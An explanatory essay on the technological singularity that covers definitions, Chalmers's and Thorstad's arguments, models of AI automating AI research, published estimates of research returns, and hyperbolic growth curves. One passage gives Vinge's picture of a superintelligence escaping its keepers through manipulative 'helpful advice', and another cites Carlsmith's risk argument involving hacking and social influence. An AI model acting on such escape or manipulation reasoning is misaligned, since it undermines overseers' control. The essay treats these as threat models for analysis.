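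The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible in any obvious way, since, as he notes, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution do look extendible, because engineers nearly always find ways to improve them. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which supports this part of the argument.

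Chalmers finds two possible objections unlikely: that human intelligence is already at or near the maximum, and that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Either would be a remarkable coincidence. It would be less remarkable if people could keep improving the method, but each improvement took far more resources than the last. AI+ would then arrive eventually, but not soon after AI.

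The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 rounds of improvement produce a machine more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But the thesis might fail. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these together gives

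1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21.

In that case the machines would never get more than about 21% above their starting point, however many generations they went through.

These figures assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what is far more intelligent. He also offers a version that doesn't need a general measure, in which a specific ability, such as programming, might help its owner create systems with more of that ability, while other abilities that people care about rise with it. But programming ability could increase greatly while the ability to do science or make peace hardly changed.

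Machines could also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work and AI systems do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, but designers running at twice the speed need only one year for the next, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, the speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics rule that out, but they may well allow speeds far beyond those of human thought. He treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. The two would reinforce each other, and even if gains in intelligence shrank, much faster machines would produce some of the same effects.

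### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Chalmers's defeaters include disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of energy or money, and a lack of will, which he considers the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power might then develop AI+ first.

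He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, since the argument would then show only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. Even so, the qualification limits his conclusion to what intelligent systems would be able to do, and the conclusion includes no probability that they will do it.

### Reasons for putting this event at the centre

One can define the singularity as the event Good described without accepting his argument. A sceptic can say that the singularity would be the creation of a superhuman mind and that it will never happen. The definition therefore has to be justified separately from Good's argument.

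Creating superintelligence connects the other ideas that people attach to the word "singularity", since minds greater than ours could both speed up progress and make it harder to foresee. The explanation works less well in reverse, because being unable to foresee progress wouldn't create such minds.

Acceleration is a harder case because it doesn't require superintelligence and can come before it. Vinge inferred the date of superhuman intelligence from the steady improvement of computer hardware, so in his own account rapid progress helps bring about the greater mind. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) describes growth models in which technology accelerates without any AI, because larger populations have more inventors and better technology supports larger populations.

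Sandberg also describes a case where machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year until it passes ours, so a superhuman mind arrives without any acceleration. People barely notice differences between machines far below the human level but readily notice them near it, so steady progress would look like a sudden jump. If acceleration and unpredictability both appeared, a superhuman mind would therefore be a good explanation, but they wouldn't prove that one existed.

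The superintelligence definition also makes it fairly easy to establish that the singularity has not happened. A single intellectual activity at which some human still beats the machine is enough to show that the machine isn't ultraintelligent in Good's sense, whereas the prediction definition first requires somebody to choose a quantity, an accuracy and a minimum distance. In 1996, as Chalmers reports, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. That date and Good's have both passed, and under the superintelligence definition both forecasts clearly failed.

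Bostrom's definition of superintelligence makes it easier to reject a claim that one has arrived than to confirm it. The definition covers "virtually all" domains, so a machine could still lose to humans in a few, and Bostrom doesn't specify how many losses would disqualify it. Showing that a machine surpassed every human at everything would take a very large number of tests.

In 2007 Yudkowsky complained that many definitions of the singularity "lack separate premises and conclusions". His example was an old Extropian FAQ, which defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Such a time may well come, but he asked why it would be interesting, apart from meeting the definition. By contrast, Good gave reasons to expect the event and described what should follow from it.

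Yudkowsky's complaint supports the superintelligence definition less than it first appears to. He aimed it at definitions outside his three schools, and he thought all three schools had interesting theses. The Event Horizon school also has an argument, though it already assumes the creation of a superhuman mind. The complaint applies better to versions of the prediction definition that leave out such a mind, because those versions mark a point on a scale without giving any reason to expect a break there.

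The definition also draws attention to the danger that people couldn't control such a machine. Vinge wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he didn't believe that people could keep it locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over a few years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. Vinge didn't think that building rules into the machine would solve the problem either. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

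Poor forecasting doesn't create an opponent like that. People who can't predict next year's economy will make expensive mistakes, but nothing will try to stop them from correcting those mistakes. This difference is a good reason for safety researchers to watch for superhuman minds, but a weaker reason to define the singularity by them, because AI systems might become dangerous before they reach that level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad mentions an argument by Joseph Carlsmith that relies on more ordinary abilities, including hacking, social influence and access to money and weapons. Thorstad doubts that Carlsmith has shown how these would lead to a permanent catastrophe, but the argument doesn't require a superintelligence.

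### What people have meant by the word

When Sandberg reviewed the literature, he found nine meanings of "technological singularity".

| Sandberg's label | What the singularity is | Proponents he names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change to match | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
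| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what we know now | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when posthumans succeed humans | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
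| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | The Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time | Few, if any |

Of these meanings, only the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence require greater-than-human minds by definition. But a list of meanings doesn't show how many people use each one, and Sandberg thought that most fell into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He lists Vinge under prediction but says that Vinge's essay uses several meanings. He also warns that the word "singularity" has misled people. Some assume that a singularity must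 involve something infinite, so they dismiss the idea as unphysical.

Chalmers used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, which he called perhaps the "core sense" of the term. He placed it between a loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He kept to this meaning in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries. *FAI FAQ draft*, written for an introduction to "Friendly AI", gives three meanings of the singularity and also puts the intelligence explosion first.

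Many of these writers have since stopped using the word "singularity", though they have kept the idea. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry is called *Intelligence explosion* and mentions "singularity" only as another name for it. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, no longer uses it much.

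The newer usage also sets a lower starting point. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start the process when AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with AI that can accelerate research, and suggests that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Neither starting point requires a mind greater than any human's, so people who now speak of an intelligence explosion may mean something that could begin before superintelligence exists.

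### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For the sake of argument, he grants that "general intelligence" is meaningful and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to fit the hypothesis. He compares this with the world's population, which grew so fast for part of the twentieth century that in one famous model it became infinite by 2026. He thinks a claim of such extreme growth needs correspondingly strong evidence.

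One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy catches go first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by putting vastly more money and people into research, because each unit of research achieved an eighteenth as much by the end. AIs doing research would face the same problem, however clever they were.

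When Riley Harris summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that growth can accelerate even when ideas become harder to find. Standard economic models predict this if AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers, because the supply of researchers then grows with output. A defender of the paper agreed that diminishing returns don't settle the matter, but said they were one of five reasons for doubt and that the paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. The dispute therefore depends on whether the supply of researchers would grow faster than the problems became harder, and the commenters offered no measurements of that.

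Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Better hardware also needs mines, factories and power, and he doesn't believe anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Resources and the laws of physics set further limits. Transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten atoms wide.

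Commenters on Harris's summary answered that intelligent researchers work around bottlenecks. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. One commenter said that Thorstad's argument proves too much, because bottlenecks didn't stop people from building superhuman chess programs. The chess example is weak, because a chess program can practise without new factories. But even a tenfold limit leaves room for concern, because research that ran ten times faster would do a century's work in a decade.

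Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

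But whether improvement is linear depends on the scale, as Chalmers had noticed. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad can fairly ask which scale reflects the ability to design better AI, but we can't tell from these results. They also date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't cover later systems.

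Thorstad is more convincing about the arguments for sustained growth. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence.

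Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. He supposes that a roughly constant design effort doubles the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, and says this would roughly match the historical record. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better hardware was far from constant.

One defender of the hypothesis fairly asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, could satisfy Thorstad. The commenter also argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, so intelligence could rise far above ours. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to reach those higher levels.

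If Thorstad is right, somebody could still build AI+. Its successors would improve slowly, and the explosion that Chalmers calls a singularity wouldn't occur. But someone who defines the singularity as the creation of a superhuman mind would have to say that it had happened.

### Did one community make the definition central?

A critic could also say that this definition became central only because one community cared about it. People who work on controlling superhuman minds have an obvious reason to define the singularity by the arrival of one. The history partly supports this criticism. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops held by the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted his own paper. Thorstad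 lists eleven other organisations, including the company Anthropic, where the hypothesis influenced discussions of AI risk. He says it also helped move charitable giving away from global health and towards preventing catastrophes, such as one caused by AI.

However, they didn't invent the definition, since Good and Vinge published their accounts before the Singularity Institute existed. Thorstad, who has no interest in promoting the hypothesis, says that the version based on recursive self-improvement is perhaps the best known. The critic's explanation fits the definition's dominance in philosophy and AI safety, and it may also explain why the word's other meanings have survived so well elsewhere.

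Members of the community don't entirely agree among themselves, either. One commenter on Harris's summary defined the singularity as growth that multiplies the economy more than tenfold in a decade (about 26% a year). The commenter thought such growth might come close to implying AI systems much smarter than unaided humans, but that people could still easily remain in control of them. Under this definition, someone could announce a singularity from economic statistics without first showing that a greater-than-human mind existed.

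### What the definition implies about timing

Under the superintelligence definition, there can be no singularity without a superhuman mind, however fast the world changes. Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches" if no such mind was created. A contributor to Edge, a website for essays on science and ideas, later wrote that we were getting this glut. The contributor applied Vinge's definition correctly, though the essay's claim that nobody who mattered saw any reason to create a singularity now looks wrong.

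Building an AGI would not be enough either. Chalmers allows decades between AI and AI+ (a mind greater than any human's), and decades more between AI+ and AI++. Two people could therefore agree about what every machine can do and still date the singularity decades apart, if one dated it from the first AI+ and the other from the first AI++.

They would also need to agree on which humans to compare the machines with. Chalmers uses present-day humans as the standard and counts people with brain implants or similar extensions as artificial systems. Otherwise, people might enhance themselves as fast as the machines improved, and no machine would ever pass the most intelligent human. His rule also means that the first superhuman mind could belong to an enhanced person.

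Chalmers also suggests that a system well below the human level might be able to improve itself or design better successors. If each successor could do the same, they would pass through AI and AI+ on the way to AI++. He saw no clear example of such a system in 2010. If one existed, the creation of a superhuman mind would be a stage in the explosion rather than its cause, and under the superintelligence definition, the singularity would begin after the explosion had started.

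## Whether AI research can speed up before a superintelligence exists

AI that is no better than a human researcher could speed up AI research if it did enough of the work, and the faster research might then produce a superintelligence. I. J. Good described the opposite order, with the superintelligence coming before the intelligence explosion.

AI research can speed up before a superintelligence exists because progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on how clever each one is. A good human researcher takes years to train, whereas a company that owns one AI system of the same quality can run as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for this. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, Jakub Pachocki,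 the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to GovAI's summary, which has the same title, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.

Companies have already automated parts of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some minor examples, in which people used AI to find better ways to train neural networks, help write code for new AI systems, and run experiments that improve those systems step by step.

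### When a feedback loop speeds up

AI that helps improve AI forms a feedback loop, but such a loop doesn't have to accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats this as a general question of when feedback makes growth accelerate. Economists usually approach it with Charles Jones's 1995 model of research.

Let A be the capability of AI, measured by the efficiency of its algorithms. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system to a given level. Let E be research effort. The model is then

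growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as AI improves, which was one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an explosion.

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, progress slows as A rises, because A^(−β) falls. Companies can keep the growth rate steady only by putting in more and more effort.

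Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do roughly the work of twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Writing E as k × A gives

growth rate of A = c × (k × A)^λ × A^(−β) = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Only A varies on the right, so the growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β. Equivalently, the returns to research, r = λ/β, must be larger than 1. If r is 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each improvement still helps to produce the next one, but the growth rate falls.

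The size of r also affects how much growth would accelerate. Since λ − β equals β × (r − 1), each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β(r−1)). The table shows an invented case in which β is 0.5 and, when AI takes over the research, A is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| r (illustrative) | Change in the growth rate each time A doubles | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
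|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by 7% | Never |
| 1 | None | Never |
| 1.2 | Rises by 7% | 8.2 years |
| 1.9 | Rises by 37% | 1.8 years |

Solving the equation gives the times in the last column, which are 0.9 / (β × (r − 1) × ln 3) years. If the arrival of the AI researchers doubled the initial growth rate, these times would halve. In the two lower rows, A becomes infinite in the model soon afterwards, but the model would stop describing any real machine well before then.

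The model does not assume a greater-than-human mind. AI research would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1, whether the AI researchers were mediocre or brilliant, although brilliant ones would start from a faster pace.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from past growth in A and E. If A has grown at a steady rate, the extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty. This means λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E.

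*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, led the team of nine economists and AI researchers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They also collect other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and using those instead changes r a great deal.

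| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the largest scale | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.10 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If effort had doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be 1.6.

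In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put a lot of probability on r being above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. They attribute this uncertainty mainly to the data. For example, they estimated the effort that went into language models by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out everything that language researchers borrowed from the rest of AI.

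The September paper gives higher estimates of the returns to research. According to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, drawn from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and such returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

On these figures, r could easily be above or below 1. The estimates are less independent than the number of papers suggests, because the same few people write many of them. Whitfill also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, and Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote the September one. A larger problem is that every estimate comes from a period when people did nearly all the research and had more chips each year. Nobody has observed the returns to a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips.

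### Chips, experiments and data

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments.

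Better researchers might get more from each experiment by choosing it more carefully or running it at a smaller scale. Perhaps the most important open question about the loop is whether that could make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how AI companies responded when the relative prices of staff and computing changed, but their findings were inconclusive.

Small experiments also help less if improvements work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for the largest training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until T increases. Cunningham and colleagues point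 out, though, that researchers may have developed such algorithms because computing power was growing so fast, and that researchers with a fixed supply might have looked for different ones.

Data could be another limit, since some researchers argue that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in preparing training data.

Any of these limits could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI greatly improves the parts of the work that suit it and then stalls on the rest. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing in that stage, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results people can check easily, such as making existing software run faster. It is harder to check whether a new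 basic design for a model is better.

The loop could also be stronger than r alone suggests. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one helps the others. In this model, automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and increases the benefit that each field gets from the others. More capable AI can also earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to work more slowly than the one through algorithms.

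### The part that AI does not do

Human labour is a limit too as long as AI does only some of the work. Here is an illustration. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and that AI makes a share s of the work instant, while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 100 × (1 − s) days, so it runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI makes 26% of the work in a 100-day project instant, the project takes 74 days and runs 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to make half of the work instant. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks relied on it.

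Anthropic says it has run into the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's AI system Claude produced more code, the staff who check it became the constraint.

The example can also mislead, because it assumes that AI doesn't speed up the remaining work and that the amount of work stays the same. Suppose instead that AI made 26% of a project instant, doubled the speed of another 64% and didn't affect the last 10%. The project would take 42 days and run about 2.4 times as fast. But a company might use AI mostly for extra work that nobody would have bothered to do before. AI's share of the work would then rise, but projects would take just as long.

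### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that publicly available tests measure what an AI system can do but can't show how much it speeds up AI research inside the companies that build it. Most of the evidence on that speedup therefore comes from those companies, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

Anthropic published the most direct measurement in September 2026. It used a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, to place its research on the scale. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads",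 AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use with no human involvement.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of that work. Anthropic found no area of the work at level 5.

This is a very fast rise, even if part of it reflects a generous reading of the records. But the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because a level-4 share of 26% would speed up progress by well under a factor of two if AI did little for the rest of the work.

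In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time.) The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

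These figures mostly measure how much work people hand over to agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace. If three agents spend a day on a task that a person would have finished in a morning, that still counts as three agent-workdays.

OpenAI's data on results are more useful. From January to July, agents generally became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown greatly. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than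 these measures do.

Two outsiders, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, have also studied how well AI does research on its own. Their paper *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, draws lessons from four attempts. They found weaknesses both in carrying out the research and in "taste", or coming up with good ideas. Four attempts are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that a lack of good ideas was not the only problem.

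METR tested AI models on a task where success is easy to measure, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Programmers had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, letting each spend up to $10,000, and that they made only small contributions. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, most of it on ideas that failed, so the remaining improvements were hard for anyone to find.

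*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low branches, so it speeds up the start of the harvest and then runs out of fruit. The feedback loop depends on whether each new model can reach higher, and some evidence suggests that it can. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The agents were supposed to lack this kind of judgement, although choosing one step is easier than choosing a whole programme of research.

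### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

When AI does only part of the research, r no longer settles the matter. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also covers this case. AI progress keeps accelerating, without any increase in staff or chips, if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the other. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Past training runs suggest that the last factor is about 6.5 on this scale. If r is 1, the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

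Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8, when Anthropic's models gained 16 points. At the start, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

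The engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion safer. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, but 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

However, two other assumptions could reverse the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so the 9% would exceed it. The calculation also spreads the gain evenly over the whole period, but Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point. Their result is the best estimate available, though they acknowledge that it is rough. Two of them write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

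A strong feedback loop should eventually make AI progress faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic seemed to make half a year's normal progress in two months, and discusses whether a faster trend has begun. A single jump isn't enough to tell, because companies release models at irregular intervals, and one unusually good model looks the same as the start of a faster trend until several more models have followed it.

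The September paper doesn't claim that an explosion is under way. GovAI's summary calls the evidence preliminary but says that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account of the paper, reports that the researchers who wrote it consider an explosion uncertain and accept that the same two obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could stop one. Several of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the evidence well but also have a professional stake in how important the subject seems.

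### Whether the start of the loop is the start of the singularity

If the loop becomes strong, it will probably do so gradually. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose over several months, and no single week stands out as the start. Research could also speed up substantially before AI has taken over all of it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic's assessment of these risks for missing this possibility.

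People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR's researchers found that some writers, including Musk, use the term as soon as AI contributes anything to better AI. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the loosest definition, but under the strictest it hasn't begun at Anthropic, which found no fully autonomous work.

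The case for dating the singularity from the start of the loop is that if several years of accelerating research produced a superintelligence, the turning point would be in those years. An early date is also more useful to governments. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and limit how fast capabilities grow. Those measures would do little good if people waited for a superintelligence before deciding that the singularity had started.

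The case against is that a feedback loop can start without producing a superintelligence. If r is below 1, or chips run short, AI research would speed up for a while and then slow down again. Anyone who had announced the singularity would have to retract the claim or apply the word to a few productive years in software engineering. Vinge would have counted those years among his "technical riches", because they produced no greater mind. The start also has no natural boundary, since a share of 26% is no more a threshold than 10% or 50%.

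Someone could instead date the singularity to the point at which the acceleration becomes self-sustaining. People can test whether AI research has reached that point, and it could do so before any machine surpasses human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has not done so yet. Reaching that point might not change much outside the laboratories. The same researchers think AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms and other easily checked work while its more general abilities, and the economy, improve at an ordinary pace. The change would also be hard to notice at the time. In the invented case above, with r at 1.2, A would have to double ten times, a thousandfold improvement, before the growth rate doubled.

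## What long-run growth data show

If AI were transforming the world as deeply as Musk and Altman suggest, the change should eventually appear in statistics on population, output and invention. Several writers have looked for a singularity in such figures, some of which go back two million years. One team fitted a curve that reaches infinity in November 2026. Other writers think the acceleration ended in the 1960s, or that the industrial revolution was the singularity.

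### How a curve can reach infinity

In exponential growth, a quantity N grows by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. It can become enormous, but it is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with N. The simplest case is

dN/dt = kN²,

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of kN, so whenever N doubles, its growth rate doubles too. Dividing by N² instead and integrating gives

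1/N = k(T − t), or N = 1/(k(T − t)),

where T is a date that depends on k and the starting size. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit.

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. If T is 100 years away, N doubles after 50 years, again after 25 more and again after another 12½, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. An exponential that also doubled in the first 50 years would only quadruple over the century.

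Sandberg describes a feedback between population and technology that might make a population grow hyperbolically. If twice as many people make twice as many inventions, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population.

### The population that was due to become infinite

Thorstad's example of a population that becomes infinite by 2026 comes from an article that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, as Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts. Their formula was

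N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola above. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way.

In mid-1960, 66.37 years remained. Raising 66.37 to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives 2.8 billion people. In mid-2026, 0.37 years remained, and the formula gives about 480 billion people. The table compares these and other mid-year values with rounded United Nations estimates.

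| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For 7 October 2026, 37 days before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people.

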